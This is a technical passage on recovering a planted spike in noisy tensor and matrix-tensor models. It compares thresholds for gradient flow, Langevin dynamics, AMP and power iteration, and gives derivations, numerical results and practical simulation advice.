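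The opposite test keeps the noise fixed and changes the shape of the signal. As shown earlier, when the signal's exponent is a real number below 2, gradient flow can succeed at constant $\lambda$ in noise with exponentially many critical points. Ros and colleagues counted the minima for different signals in the noise of an order-3 tensor. A linear signal $\lambda m$ shifts the minima on the equator, and only one minimum is left once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.73. A quadratic signal $\lambda m^2$ changes the curvature at those minima, and the last of them become unstable at $\lambda\approx1.46$. A cubic signal $\lambda m^3$ does neither, so they persist at every finite $\lambda$.

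For gradient flow, the two explanations therefore describe parts of one mechanism. The noise creates spurious minima, and the signal's curvature at the typical starting overlap determines whether they persist. Because that curvature is of order $\lambda N^{-(k-2)/2}$, counting minima and comparing forces give the same exponent. For Langevin dynamics, entropy alone is enough to explain the stall in the limit of large $N$, though the noise may add to the delay.

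### What the proofs leave open

A short argument using the ingredients of the recovery proof rules out fast recovery below the threshold. Let $\lambda=N^\alpha$, and let $\sigma=(k-2)/2-\alpha>0$ be the shortfall in the exponent. The argument compares the gradient flow with the path that the noise alone would produce from the same random start.

1. By the rotation argument from the recovery proof, the noise-only path is uniformly distributed over the sphere at each fixed time. Its overlap therefore stays near $N^{-1/2}$, up to an arbitrarily small power of $N$.
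2. While the true overlap is also near $N^{-1/2}$, the signal separates the two paths at a speed of at most about $k\lambda N^{-(k-1)/2}$ in units of the radius, which is of order $N^{-1/2-\sigma}$.
3. The curvature of the noise landscape can amplify an existing separation, but at most at a constant exponential rate $\Lambda$. After a time $t$ the separation is at most of order $N^{-1/2-\sigma}e^{\Lambda t}$.

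The separation stays below $N^{-1/2}$ until $t$ is close to $(\sigma/\Lambda)\log N$, and the overlap cannot become large before then. Therefore, $(k-2)/2$ is the exact exponent for recovery in order-one time from a uniform start. The comparison fails beyond times of order $\log N$, because the bound in step 3 then allows the signal's tiny effect to grow to the size of the sphere.

Nobody has proved that the flow still fails after a polynomial time. Ben Arous and colleagues conjectured this kind of failure for Langevin dynamics from a uniform start, and expected the threshold to be sharp for local optimisation in general. Das and Schramm report that Bandeira, Maillard, Nickl and Wang later stated the same conjecture for local Markov chains at a fixed temperature. In October 2026 Das and Schramm still described it as open, both for spikes with entries $\pm1$ and, in the second part of their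 work, for the sphere.

The theorem on free-energy wells comes close to settling the matter but does not, because its starting distribution depends on the noise. Nobody could sample from that distribution exactly in practice, since the data contain only the sum of noise and spike. Das and Schramm say such starts are arguably closer to the worst case than to a random point.

The proof also relies on the process starting in equilibrium within the well. A uniform start is the equilibrium for $\beta=0$, so Langevin dynamics at a fixed $\beta>0$ begins far from its own equilibrium. Typical uniform points have probability of order $e^{-cN}$ under the Gibbs measure, for some $c>0$, while the well guarantees only that escape has probability about $e^{-N^{2\varepsilon}}$ under that measure, so escape could be that rare in equilibrium and still happen from almost every uniform start. Das and Schramm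 therefore doubt that the existing arguments from free-energy barriers can prove the conjecture.

Even this partial result has not been proved at zero temperature. The theorem requires a finite $\beta$, and as $\beta$ grows, the noise-only Gibbs measure concentrates near the deepest valleys of the noise, which are nothing like a random starting point. A proof for gradient flow would have to follow a single path for a long time, even though its past depends on the same random landscape, and show that it settles near a spurious minimum before the signal takes effect.

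Such a proof cannot treat all points on the equator alike, because Langevin dynamics finds the spike from the equatorial passes, even at constant $\lambda$. With a pure signal there are no such passes, and at constant $\lambda$ and positive temperature the dynamics takes exponentially long to find the spike from every start on the equator. The noise in the tensor therefore creates a few points from which the dynamics can escape, as well as the traps, and a lower bound for the uniform start has to show that a typical path misses these points.

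## Predicting recovery when a matrix is observed too: an exact threshold

For a tensor alone, theory gives the scale of the signal that gradient flow needs, $N^{(k-2)/2}$, but no sharp constant. When a noisy matrix containing the same spike is also observed, a formula predicts the exact threshold for recovery from a random start, and the signal strengths at that threshold stay fixed as $N$ grows. For an order-3 tensor with noise variance 1, the formula predicts that recovery requires the matrix's noise variance to be below one half. The formula follows both from the landscape and from equations for the motion. It has not been proved, but the numerical evidence for it is good.

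### Two observations of one spike

Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2018), in *Marvels and pitfalls of the Langevin algorithm in noisy high-dimensional inference*, introduced the *matrix-tensor model* as a test case for local algorithms. The data are a symmetric matrix and a symmetric tensor,

$$Y_{ij} = \sqrt{N}\,v_iv_j + \eta_{ij}, \qquad T_{i_1\dots i_k} = \sqrt{N(k-1)!}\;v_{i_1}\cdots v_{i_k} + \eta_{i_1\dots i_k},$$

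where the matrix noise has variance $\Delta_2$ and the tensor noise has variance $\Delta_k$. The signals have a fixed size, so $1/\Delta_2$ and $1/\Delta_k$ measure how clean the two observations are. In the units of the earlier sections, the matrix has $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{2\Delta_2}$ and the tensor has $\lambda=1/\sqrt{k\Delta_k}$. On its own, the matrix passes its BBP transition at $\Delta_2=1$.

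Maximum likelihood divides the contribution of each observation by its noise variance. On the sphere of radius $\sqrt N$, the loss is then, up to a constant,

$$L(x) = L_0(x) - N\,Q(m), \qquad \mathbb{E}[L_0(x)L_0(y)] = N\,Q\!\left(\frac{x\cdot y}{N}\right), \qquad Q(x) = \frac{x^k}{k\Delta_k}+\frac{x^2}{2\Delta_2}.$$

The function $Q$ describes both the signal and the noise, and its derivatives contain everything the threshold depends on:

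- $Q'(1) = 1/\Delta_k + 1/\Delta_2$ is the variance of each component of the noise gradient.
- $Q''(1) = (k-1)/\Delta_k + 1/\Delta_2$ sets the curvatures of the noise landscape, which at a random point fill the range from $-2\sqrt{Q''(1)}$ to $2\sqrt{Q''(1)}$.
- $Q''(0) = 1/\Delta_2$ is the strength of the signal's downward curvature at the equator, for any $k\ge3$.

Because of this last quantity, a signal strength that stays constant as $N$ grows can be enough for recovery. For a pure tensor the quantity is zero, so $\lambda$ has to grow with $N$. The matrix adds a pull of $m/\Delta_2$. At a random start this is of order $N^{-1/2}$, the same order as the noise push, so the outcome depends on the two variances and not on $N$.

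Another reason to study the model, according to the 2018 paper, is that AMP is conjectured to be the best polynomial-time algorithm for it. In the pure tensor model, unfolding beats AMP by a power of $N$. In this model, the tensor noise stays at a constant level, far above what unfolding can handle, so the known fast methods have to find the spike through the matrix.

The main example below uses $k=3$ and $\Delta_3=1$. This tensor has $\lambda=0.58$, less than half the information-theoretic threshold of 1.21, so it gives no information about the spike on its own. Near the equator it contributes only noise, but it becomes useful once the matrix has produced a sizeable overlap with the spike.

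### Threshold minima that open towards the spike

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues derived the gradient-flow threshold in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* by asking which spurious minima can trap a random start, and when these minima stop being minima. At a critical point with zero overlap, the Hessian has the same distribution as

$$\sqrt{Q''(1)}\;\big[\,G + t\,I - \theta\,ee^\top\big], \qquad \theta = \frac{Q''(0)}{\sqrt{Q''(1)}}.$$

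The random matrix $G$, with eigenvalues between $-2$ and $2$, and the direction $e$ towards the spike are the same as for the pure tensor. The shift $t$ comes from the curvature of the sphere. If $L_k$ and $L_2$ are the parts of the loss due to the tensor and the matrix, then

$$t = -\frac{kL_k+2L_2}{N\sqrt{Q''(1)}},$$

so $t$ is larger at deeper points.

A critical point with $t<2$ has a number of downhill directions proportional to $N$, so the flow can get past it. The threshold minima, whose lowest curvatures just reach zero, lie at $t=2$. They are the widest and most numerous minima, and physicists who study glasses expect a descent from a random point to end among them. This expectation is a working hypothesis of the landscape argument.

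Now add the term $-\theta\,ee^\top$. By the BBP result for random matrices, it leaves the edge of the spectrum unchanged while $\theta\le1$. Beyond $\theta=1$, one eigenvalue splits off below the bulk and sits at $\sqrt{Q''(1)}\,(t-\theta-1/\theta)$. At a threshold minimum, where $t=2$, this equals

$$-\sqrt{Q''(1)}\;\frac{(\theta-1)^2}{\theta},$$

which is negative as soon as $\theta$ exceeds 1. The corresponding eigenvector has squared overlap $1-1/\theta^2$ with $e$. Each typical threshold minimum therefore becomes a saddle, with a single isolated downhill direction that leads partly towards the spike or its opposite.

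The predicted threshold is thus $\theta=1$, or $Q''(0)^2=Q''(1)$. This is a quadratic equation in $1/\Delta_2$, and gradient flow should succeed when

$$\frac1{\Delta_2} > \frac12\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{4(k-1)}{\Delta_k}}\right).$$

For $k=3$ and $\Delta_3=1$, the right-hand side is $(1+\sqrt9)/2=2$.

Under this formula, a cleaner tensor requires a cleaner matrix, even though it carries more information about the spike. For $k=3$, the threshold on $1/\Delta_2$ rises from 2 at $\Delta_3=1$ to 3 at $\Delta_3=1/3$ and 5 at $\Delta_3=0.1$. This happens because the likelihood gives the tensor more weight in the loss when $\Delta_k$ is smaller, which amplifies its remaining noise along with its signal. Near the equator, all of the tensor's curvature comes from its noise, so the extra weight only makes the landscape rougher.

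Spurious minima below the threshold level remain minima up to a slightly larger $\theta$. They have $t>2$, so the isolated eigenvalue is still positive when it first leaves the bulk, and it turns negative only when $\theta+1/\theta$ exceeds $t$. According to Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, these deeper minima do not prevent recovery, because the probability that a random start lies in one of their basins tends to zero as the dimension grows.

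### The same condition from the dynamics

The second derivation does not assume which minima matter. It starts from equations that describe the flow itself in the limit of large $N$.

For the pure tensor, the equation for the overlap was not closed, because the noise push depends on the whole position $x$. The equations become closed if one also tracks how the path relates to its own past. Let $C(t,t')$ be the overlap between the positions at times $t$ and $t'$. Let $R(t,t')$ be the *response*, which measures how much a small extra force at time $t'$ shifts the position at time $t$. As $N\to\infty$ at fixed times, $C$, $R$ and the overlap $m$ with the spike stop fluctuating from run to run and satisfy

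$$\frac{dm}{dt}+\mu(t)\,m(t) = Q'(m(t))+\int_0^t Q''(C(t,s))\,R(t,s)\,m(s)\,ds,$$

$$\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial t}+\mu(t)\Big)R(t,t') = \int_{t'}^t Q''(C(t,s))\,R(t,s)\,R(s,t')\,ds,$$

$$\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial t}+\mu(t)\Big)C(t,t') = m(t')\,Q'(m(t))+\int_0^{t'}Q'(C(t,s))\,R(t',s)\,ds+\int_0^t Q''(C(t,s))\,R(t,s)\,C(s,t')\,ds.$$

In this subsection $t$ is time, not the shift of the Hessian. The multiplier $\mu(t)$ keeps the point on the sphere, and the condition $C(t,t)=1$ determines its value. In the first equation, $Q'(m)$ is the force from the signal. The integral is the systematic effect of the noise, which arises because the landscape is smooth, so the force at the current position depends on where the path has already been.

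Crisanti, Horner, Sommers, Cugliandolo and Kurchan developed such equations for spin glasses in the 1990s, and mathematicians later proved them for closely related models without a spike. The versions with a spike come from a physicist's derivation.

If $m=0$ at the start, it stays zero, and the equations reduce to those of a spin glass. Their long-time behaviour is the *ageing solution*, in which the motion slows down as the run goes on. The point eventually hardly moves over any fixed interval, so $C$ is close to 1 there, but over an interval comparable to the age of the run it still travels a noticeable distance along the nearly flat directions around threshold minima. The response has a fast part, which depends only on $t-t'$ and fades in a finite time, and a slow part, which is so weak that its total over any fixed interval tends to zero.

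To find out whether this solution is stable, start with a tiny overlap $\delta$ and look for growth of the form $m=\delta e^{\Lambda t}$.

1. For small $m$, the signal's pull is $Q'(m)\approx Q''(0)\,m$.
2. In the memory integral, the slow part of the response contributes nothing to leading order. The fast part contributes $Q''(1)\hat R\,m$, where $\hat R=\int_0^\infty R_{\text{fast}}(\tau)e^{-\Lambda\tau}d\tau$.
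3. The overlap equation becomes $\Lambda = -\mu_\infty+Q''(0)+Q''(1)\hat R$, where $\mu_\infty$ is the limit of the multiplier.

The ageing solution has $\mu_\infty = 2\sqrt{Q''(1)}$, the value at which the lowest curvatures touch zero. At $\Lambda=0$ it has $\hat R=1/\sqrt{Q''(1)}$. Inserting both gives $Q''(0)=\sqrt{Q''(1)}$, or $\theta=1$. So the ageing solution becomes unstable at the same point where the threshold minima open.

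The two calculations also agree on how fast the escape is. The fast part of the response equation reads $\hat R\,(\Lambda+\mu_\infty-Q''(1)\hat R)=1$. According to step 3, the bracket equals $Q''(0)$, so $\hat R=1/Q''(0)$ and

$$\Lambda = \sqrt{Q''(1)}\left(\theta+\frac1\theta-2\right)=\sqrt{Q''(1)}\;\frac{(\theta-1)^2}{\theta}.$$

This is the size of the negative curvature found from the Hessian. The expression is also positive for $\theta<1$, but it does not apply there, because for $\Lambda\ge0$ the integral $\hat R$ is at most $1/\sqrt{Q''(1)}$, and $1/Q''(0)$ satisfies this bound only if $\theta\ge1$.

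From a random start, the overlap has to grow from about $N^{-1/2}$, which takes about $\log N/(2\Lambda)$ time. The papers describe a recovery time that does not grow with $N$ because they fix a small initial overlap before letting $N$ go to infinity. As $\theta$ approaches the threshold from above, $\Lambda$ goes to zero and the escape time diverges like $(\theta-1)^{-2}$.

### Runs on either side of the threshold

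Sarao Mannelli and colleagues solved the equations numerically for $k=3$, $\Delta_3=1$ and four values of $1/\Delta_2$. The table lists their results alongside values from the formulas. The loss at a stall is that of the threshold minima, and the landscape and the ageing solution give the same expression for it.

| $1/\Delta_2$ | $\theta$ | Lowest curvature at a threshold minimum | Threshold loss divided by $N$ | Outcome | Final overlap |
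|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0 | −1.57 | Stall | 0 |
| 1.9 | 0.96 | 0 | −1.69 | Stall | 0 |
| 2.3 | 1.11 | −0.022 | −1.81 | Recovery | 0.81 |
| 2.7 | 1.25 | −0.105 | −1.92 | Recovery | 0.84 |

At 1.5 and 1.9, the loss levels off at the threshold value and stays there. At 2.3 and 2.7, it first levels off near the threshold value, as if the run had stalled, and later drops to the level of the good minimum. Based on the growth rates, for $N=10{,}000$ the overlap should take roughly 200 units of time at 2.3 and 45 at 2.7 to grow from 0.01 to order one.

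The run at 2.3 succeeds although spurious minima are still present. The formula for the average number of minima gives about $e^{0.0006N}$ of them at zero overlap, all with unusually stable Hessians. Ignoring the factors in front of the exponential, that is only a few hundred at a realistic size such as $N=10{,}000$. At 2.7 there are no spurious minima.

A better test of the formula uses solutions computed before it was derived. In *Passed & Spurious*, Sarao Mannelli, Krzakala and colleagues (2019) solved the same equations, measured the time at which the overlap reaches half its final value, and extrapolated to the point where this time diverges. They found $1/\Delta_2=1.97$ for $\Delta_3=1$ and 1.35 for $\Delta_3=4$. The formula, which has no adjustable parameters, gives 2 and 1.37.

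*Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* also reports direct simulations at $N=65{,}535$. A full order-3 tensor of that size has about $5\times10^{13}$ distinct entries, too many to store. The simulations therefore used a diluted system with $N^2\approx4\times10^9$ tensor entries and $N^{3/2}\approx1.7\times10^7$ matrix entries, and rescaled the noise so that the mean and covariance of the loss stayed the same to leading order. The system cannot be diluted much further, because with fewer than about $N^{k-1}$ tensor entries the flow tends to align with only a handful of them.

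The loss, averaged over 100 runs for each setting, closely followed the equations' solution, including the temporary plateau. Some runs at $1/\Delta_2=1.9$ nevertheless found the spike, which Sarao Mannelli and colleagues attribute to finite size. The simulations support the equations, but they test a sparse substitute for the model, and the transition is not perfectly sharp even at this size.

### Where other methods succeed

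Gradient flow is not the best algorithm for this model. The table lists the value of $1/\Delta_2$ above which each method succeeds, for an order-3 tensor at two noise levels. The last row gives the value at which all spurious minima have disappeared.

| | Condition | $\Delta_3=1$ | $\Delta_3=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal AMP | $Q''(0)=1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Langevin dynamics at temperature 1 | $Q''(0)=\max\big(1,\sqrt{2/\Delta_3}\big)$ | 1.41 | 1 |
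| Maximum-likelihood AMP | $Q''(0)=\sqrt{Q'(1)}$ | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| Gradient flow | $Q''(0)=\sqrt{Q''(1)}$ | 2 | 1.37 |
| No spurious minima left | from the count of minima | 2.57 | 1.57 |

As the tensor noise grows without limit, all five values tend to 1, the BBP point of the matrix.

*Bayes-optimal AMP* aims at the average of $x$ over the posterior distribution, which is the estimate with the smallest mean squared error. Its squared overlap $q$ follows

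$$q_{t+1} = 1-\frac{1}{1+q_t/\Delta_2+q_t^{k-1}/\Delta_k}.$$

A tiny $q$ grows by a factor $1/\Delta_2$ per step, so the threshold is $1/\Delta_2=1$ for any level of tensor noise. At $\Delta_3=1$ this is also the information-theoretic threshold. For $\Delta_3<1$, recovery is possible in principle in part of the region $1/\Delta_2<1$, but AMP fails there, as in the pure tensor model.

*Maximum-likelihood AMP* looks for the minimum of the same loss as gradient flow. For this version, the state evolution in *Passed & Spurious* is

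$$m_{t+1} = \frac{Q'(m_t)}{\sqrt{Q'(1)+Q'(m_t)^2}},$$

and a small overlap grows when $Q''(0)>\sqrt{Q'(1)}$.

The two versions of AMP have different thresholds because they scale an uncertain estimate differently. The Bayes-optimal estimate is a short vector when the data contain little information about the hidden vector. The tensor term contains $k-1$ copies of this estimate, so tensor noise has little effect at the start. The maximum-likelihood version rescales the estimate to full length at every step, so the tensor noise has its full effect.

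Gradient flow's condition is even stricter than AMP's, with $Q''(1)$ in place of $Q'(1)$. AMP's correction term removes the effect of past noise, so the signal only has to outweigh a fresh noise gradient, whose variance per component is $Q'(1)$. Gradient flow has no such correction, so it has to overcome the curvature of the landscape where it has settled. For a matrix alone, $Q'(1)=Q''(1)$, so the two conditions are the same.

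At $\Delta_3=1$ and $1/\Delta_2=1.9$, gradient flow ends with no overlap with the spike, although its own loss has a minimum with an overlap of 0.770. Maximum-likelihood AMP finds that minimum, and Bayes-optimal AMP reaches an overlap of 0.775. When gradient flow does succeed, it reaches the same overlap as maximum-likelihood AMP, so its weakness is failing to leave the equator rather than finding a worse minimum.

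In *Computational Thresholds in Multi-Modal Learning via the Spiked Matrix-Tensor Model* (2025), Tabanelli, Mergny and colleagues found the same penalty when the matrix and the tensor share one hidden vector and each also contains others. They used maximum-likelihood AMP as a stand-in for gradient methods and showed that the matrix part is much harder to recover when both observations are fitted together than when the matrix is fitted alone. Estimating the matrix first and then the tensor restored the Bayes-optimal thresholds.

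A simple spectral method also avoids the penalty. An anonymous conference reviewer of the paper by Sarao Mannelli and colleagues objected that a random start is artificial here, because the top eigenvector of the matrix correlates with the spike whenever $\Delta_2<1$. The objection is right as practical advice. The model is still useful because it shows exactly how a rough landscape makes gradient flow from a random start fail, even where a simpler method can recover the spike.

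### When the last spurious minima disappear

The last row of the table marks the *trivialisation* of the landscape, beyond which all remaining minima overlap with the spike (up to sign) as much as the best ones do. *Passed & Spurious* computes this point with the Kac–Rice formula. For odd $k$ the calculation must cover a range of overlaps $m$, because the tensor's signal changes sign with $m$ and shifts the band of spurious minima towards negative values. Checking only $m=0$ would place the transition slightly too early.

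Trivialisation is neither necessary for recovery nor a guarantee of speed. Between $1/\Delta_2=2$ and 2.57, gradient flow succeeds despite the spurious minima. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also observed that the flow is already very slow in landscapes with no spurious minima, because the growth rate $\Lambda$ is small there. At $\Delta_3=4$, $\Lambda$ is only 0.011 when the last spurious minima disappear at $1/\Delta_2=1.57$, so the overlap takes about 90 units of time to grow by a factor of $e$.

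### Langevin dynamics and the effect of temperature

At temperature 1, Langevin dynamics on this loss has the posterior distribution as its equilibrium, so a sufficiently long run would give the Bayes-optimal estimate. In practice, it can also get stuck near the equator. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues solved the corresponding equations for $k=3$ and $\Delta_3=1$ from an initial overlap of $10^{-40}$. The power law they fitted to the time the dynamics needs diverges at $\Delta_2\approx0.72$, or $1/\Delta_2\approx1.39$. Its exponent is 2.24, close to the value of 2 that the growth rate above gives for gradient flow.

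Their explanation is the finite-temperature version of the argument about threshold minima. The process settles into a *threshold state*, a small region instead of a single point. Let $q$ be the overlap between two configurations drawn from the same region. At temperature $T$, these states satisfy

$$\frac{T^2}{(1-q)^2}=Q''(q),$$

and the linear calculation of the previous subsections gives instability towards the spike at $Q''(0)=T/(1-q)$. Together the two conditions read

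$$Q''(0)=\sqrt{Q''(q)}.$$

As $T\to0$, $q$ tends to 1 and this becomes the gradient-flow condition. At $T=1$ and $k=3$, it reduces to $1/\Delta_2=\sqrt{2/\Delta_3}$, which is 1.41 for $\Delta_3=1$. One figure caption in the paper inverts the ratio. If the formula gives a value below 1, the matrix's own threshold applies.

Some thermal noise therefore helps in this model. For $\Delta_3=1$, the threshold falls from 2 at $T=0$ to 1.80 at $T=0.5$ and 1.41 at $T=1$. Thermal motion within a region averages out part of the tensor's roughness, since the tensor's contribution to $Q''(q)$ shrinks like $q^{k-2}$ while the matrix's contribution stays the same.

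Oddly, a cleaner tensor still hinders recovery at temperature 1, even though the loss then uses the correct model with the correct noise levels. At $\Delta_2=0.7$, the formula predicts a stall once $\Delta_3$ falls below 0.98. In the solutions to the equations, the time to recovery grows steeply as $\Delta_3$ decreases, whereas AMP gets faster.

### Back to the pure tensor

Removing the matrix means letting $\Delta_2\to\infty$. For $k\ge3$ this gives $Q''(0)=0$ and hence $\theta=0$, however small $\Delta_k$ is. The signal then cannot destabilize the threshold minima at zero overlap, so the formula predicts that gradient flow stalls at every fixed signal strength $\lambda$.

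A random start has a nonzero overlap, so a power of $N$ reappears. At an overlap of $N^{-1/2}$, the pure tensor's $\theta$ reaches 1 when $\lambda$ is of order $N^{(k-2)/2}$, as in the earlier calculation of the band of minima. For $k=3$ and $N=10{,}000$, this happens at $\lambda\approx41$. This is only a rough guide to a finite run, because the noise also changes the overlap during the run.

The formula also gives the matrix signal needed for recovery when the tensor signal is strong. An order-3 tensor with $\lambda=20$ has $1/\Delta_3=1{,}200$. In the limit of large $N$, gradient flow on the joint loss then needs $1/\Delta_2\approx49.5$ to recover the spike, which corresponds to a matrix with $\lambda\approx5$. A matrix observed alone would reveal the spike from $\lambda=0.71$.

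### How far the formula can be trusted

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues call their formula a conjecture. Both derivations use standard arguments from theoretical physics, and there is no proof that the ageing solution predicts the outcome of a real run at finite $N$. The 2018 paper is more cautious about the corresponding Langevin formula. It notes that the process approaches the threshold states slowly, as a power of time, and leaves open whether the description is exact on long time scales. It also reports that a different estimate, based on the region where metastable states exist, did not match the solution of the equations.

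The most direct objection comes from Montanari and Wang (2026). In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, they discuss papers that assume gradient descent converges to *marginal states*, points whose lowest curvatures just reach zero, and then study the Hessian there. They grant that this analysis gives the correct picture, but say it is generally not exact in the limit of large dimension.

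The passage is about *phase retrieval*, the problem of recovering a vector from the absolute values of its products with known random vectors, and it does not mention the matrix-tensor model. The objection applies in part, because the argument about threshold minima relies on the same assumption. But an error about which marginal states the flow reaches would matter less in the matrix-tensor model. In phase retrieval, the whole spectrum of the Hessian depends on how the current point fits the data, so different marginal states can have different thresholds. In the matrix-tensor model, the bulk of the spectrum has the same shape and width everywhere on the sphere, and only the shift $t$ varies. At zero overlap, $\theta$ depends only on the two noise variances, so every marginal state gives the same condition, whatever its loss.

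The path that the noise alone would produce does not depend on $v$. So even though the path depends on the noise, the spike is a random direction relative to the Hessian at any point of that path, as the BBP result requires.

The formula does require the flow to approach $t=2$, and it is sensitive to this value. If the flow settled at $t=2.01$, the isolated eigenvalue would turn negative only at $\theta\approx1.1$, and the threshold for $\Delta_3=1$ would move from 2 to 2.29. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues tracked $t$ in the solved equations at $1/\Delta_2=1.9$ and found that it rises from 0 and converges to 2. This result and the extrapolated thresholds of 1.97 and 1.35 make a large error unlikely.

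The same mechanism also appears in phase retrieval, though the details differ. In *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026) computed when minima in that problem become unstable towards the signal and compared the result with gradient descent in dimension 512. When runs started with no overlap with the signal, the observed transition agreed very well with the point where minima at the *typical* loss become unstable, and failed runs ended at about that loss. To reduce finite-size effects, they held the overlap fixed at first, then released it.

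A proof for the matrix-tensor model would also have to connect two time scales. The closed equations hold for times that stay fixed as $N$ grows, while escaping from an overlap of $N^{-1/2}$ takes a time of order $\log N$. The same gap remains in Montanari and Wang's work. They prove that an informative negative eigenvalue appears in the Hessian along the path of gradient descent after a fixed number of steps, but they only hypothesize, with support from simulations, that it drives learning over logarithmic times.

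## Running it and reading a stall: steps, restarts and finite size

Gradient flow takes only a few lines of code to simulate, but the results are easy to misread. At sizes that fit in a computer's memory, the different powers of $N$ in the theory differ only by small factors, and a run that has stopped improving may be slow rather than trapped. Very large steps turn gradient descent into power iteration, which, below the threshold, keeps jumping between random directions instead of settling in a minimum.

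### Setting up the test

For a tensor of order 3, a test in the present units goes as follows.

1. Fill an $N\times N\times N$ array with independent standard Gaussians. The noise and the random start have the same distribution in any rotated set of axes, so one may take $v=(1,0,\dots,0)$. Planting the spike then means adding $\sqrt N\lambda$ to the single entry $Y_{111}$, and the overlap is the first coordinate of $x$ divided by $\sqrt N$.
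2. Average $Y$ over the six orderings of its indices. The loss stays the same, and the gradient then needs only one contraction.
3. Draw a random start $x$ of length $\sqrt N$ and repeat the step
$$y = x+\eta\,\frac{3}{N}\,Y[x,x],\qquad x\leftarrow \sqrt N\,\frac{y}{\|y\|},$$
where $Y[x,x]$ is the vector with entries $\sum_{j,l}Y_{ijl}x_jx_l$.
4. Do the same from $-x$.
5. Along both runs, record the loss per dimension $H/N$, the overlap and the length of the spherical gradient.
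6. Repeat everything with a new noise tensor.

At a random start the gradient has length about $\sqrt{3N}$, so one step turns the point by about 2 degrees for $\eta=0.02$ and by 60 degrees for $\eta=1$. The run follows the flow closely with $\eta=0.02$, but with $\eta=1$ it takes a different path and may end somewhere else. Because of the rescaling, even large steps do not make the run blow up, and every minimum still attracts nearby points whatever $\eta$ is.

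The best check on the step size is to repeat some runs with a smaller step. In *From Zero to Hero*, a study of gradient descent in phase retrieval, Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024) cut the step by a factor of ten while keeping the total time fixed, and the success rates hardly changed. For their large matrix-tensor simulations, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues chose a step small enough that the loss never rose and that reducing the step further made no appreciable difference. The right step size depends on how one scales the loss, so these checks are more useful than the published values.

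A success rate near one half has a standard error of 5 percentage points after 100 noise draws and 1.6 after 1,000. Each draw should be a new tensor, because many starts on one tensor share the same landscape and so measure how hard that particular tensor is.

### Small tensors hide the exponent

At $N=400$, an order-3 tensor has 64 million entries and takes 256 megabytes in single precision, but $N^{1/4}$ is only 4.5 and $N^{1/2}$ only 20. Doubling $N$ multiplies the memory by eight and raises $N^{1/4}$ by 19% and $N^{1/2}$ by 41%. At $N=10{,}000$, the size in most of the examples so far, the array would need four terabytes.

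Constants and logarithms can easily hide such small differences. For power iteration with $k=3$, the threshold is closer to $\sqrt{N/\log N}$ than to $\sqrt N$. Between $N=25$ and $N=800$, $\sqrt{N/\log N}$ grows by a factor of 3.9, and a power law fitted through the two end points has exponent 0.39. An experimenter with perfect data over that range could not tell from the slope whether the true exponent was $1/2$ with a logarithm or something smaller without one.

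Spurious minima are also scarce at these sizes. The exponential estimate gives only about 200 of them at $N=400$, and a high success rate at $N=100$ may just mean that there were hardly any minima to get stuck in.

It helps to compare gradient flow with tensor unfolding on the same tensors. Each method has a signal strength at which half its runs succeed. The ratio of gradient flow's signal strength to unfolding's should grow roughly like $N^{1/4}$, apart from logarithms, and some of the sampling error cancels in the ratio.

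### Power iteration as an infinite step

In the limit $\eta\to\infty$, the step becomes that of power iteration:

$$x \leftarrow \sqrt N\,\frac{Y[x,\dots,x]}{\|Y[x,\dots,x]\|}.$$

For odd $k$, the contraction contains an even number of copies of $x$, so $x$ and $-x$ lead to the same next point. This removes the sign problem of gradient flow, and a second run from $-x$ would only repeat the first.

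Huang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Power Iteration for Tensor PCA*, analysed a fixed number of steps, in a normalisation where their signal strength $\beta$ equals $\lambda$. What decides the outcome is the product $\lambda m_0^{k-2}$, where $m_0$ is the starting overlap. If the product is at least $N^{\varepsilon}$ for some $\varepsilon>0$, the iteration converges to the spike, and it is enough to take

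$$T \ge 1+\frac1\varepsilon\left(\frac12+\frac{2\log\lambda}{\log N}\right)$$

steps. If the product is at most $N^{-\varepsilon}$ while $\lambda$ itself is at least $N^\varepsilon$, the output after a similar number of steps is a random Gaussian direction plus a tiny error. For a random start this puts the threshold at $N^{(k-2)/2}$, with proofs on both sides, but only for a number of steps that does not grow with $N$.

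The bound on $T$ is loose. For $k=3$, $N=10{,}000$, $\lambda=300$ and $m_0=0.01$, it requires 16 steps. If we ignore the noise along $v$, the overlap rises from 0.01 to 0.03, then 0.26, then 0.999 in three steps.

Huang and colleagues show that, after convergence, each coordinate of the estimate has an approximately Gaussian error with standard deviation $1/(\sqrt N\lambda)$. In the example, this is 0.00003, while the coordinates are of size 0.01. The quantity $\langle Y,\hat v^{\otimes k}\rangle/\sqrt N$ estimates $\lambda$, with a small bias of $-(k/2-1)/\lambda$. The paper also covers negative signal strengths, where for even $k$ the iterate flips between $v$ and $-v$ forever. If a run changes sign at every step, the spike is probably negative or the code has a sign error.

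### What happens over many steps

Wu and Zhou followed power iteration for a number of steps that grows with $N$. Before the rescaling, the new iterate is $X v$ plus a noise vector with components of variance 1, where $X=\sqrt N\lambda m^{k-1}$. The noise vector has length about $\sqrt N$, and its component along $v$ is a standard Gaussian $Z$. While $X$ is much smaller than $\sqrt N$, the new overlap is therefore about $(X+Z)/\sqrt N$, and inserting this into the definition of $X$ gives

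$$X' = \gamma\,(X+Z)^{k-1},\qquad \gamma=\lambda N^{-(k-2)/2}.$$

$X$ starts at $0$, and $Z$ is new and independent at every step. This independence is the hard part to prove, because the algorithm uses the same noise tensor each time. It holds because successive iterates are nearly perpendicular, so contracting the noise with a new iterate combines the tensor's entries in a way that no earlier step has used. Only a small remainder depends on the past. Wu and Zhou control this remainder for up to $N^{1/(2(k-1))}$ steps, or until the iterate has aligned noticeably with the spike.

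Without the noise, the recursion has an unstable fixed point at $X=\gamma^{-1/(k-2)}$. Above it, $X$ grows doubly exponentially, because each step raises it to the power $k-1$. Below it, $X$ shrinks towards zero, and the next $Z$ gives another chance to exceed the fixed point. For small $\gamma$, power iteration therefore succeeds when the $Z$ drawn at some step reaches about $\gamma^{-1/(k-2)}$, which happens about once in $\exp(\tfrac12\gamma^{-2/(k-2)})$ steps.

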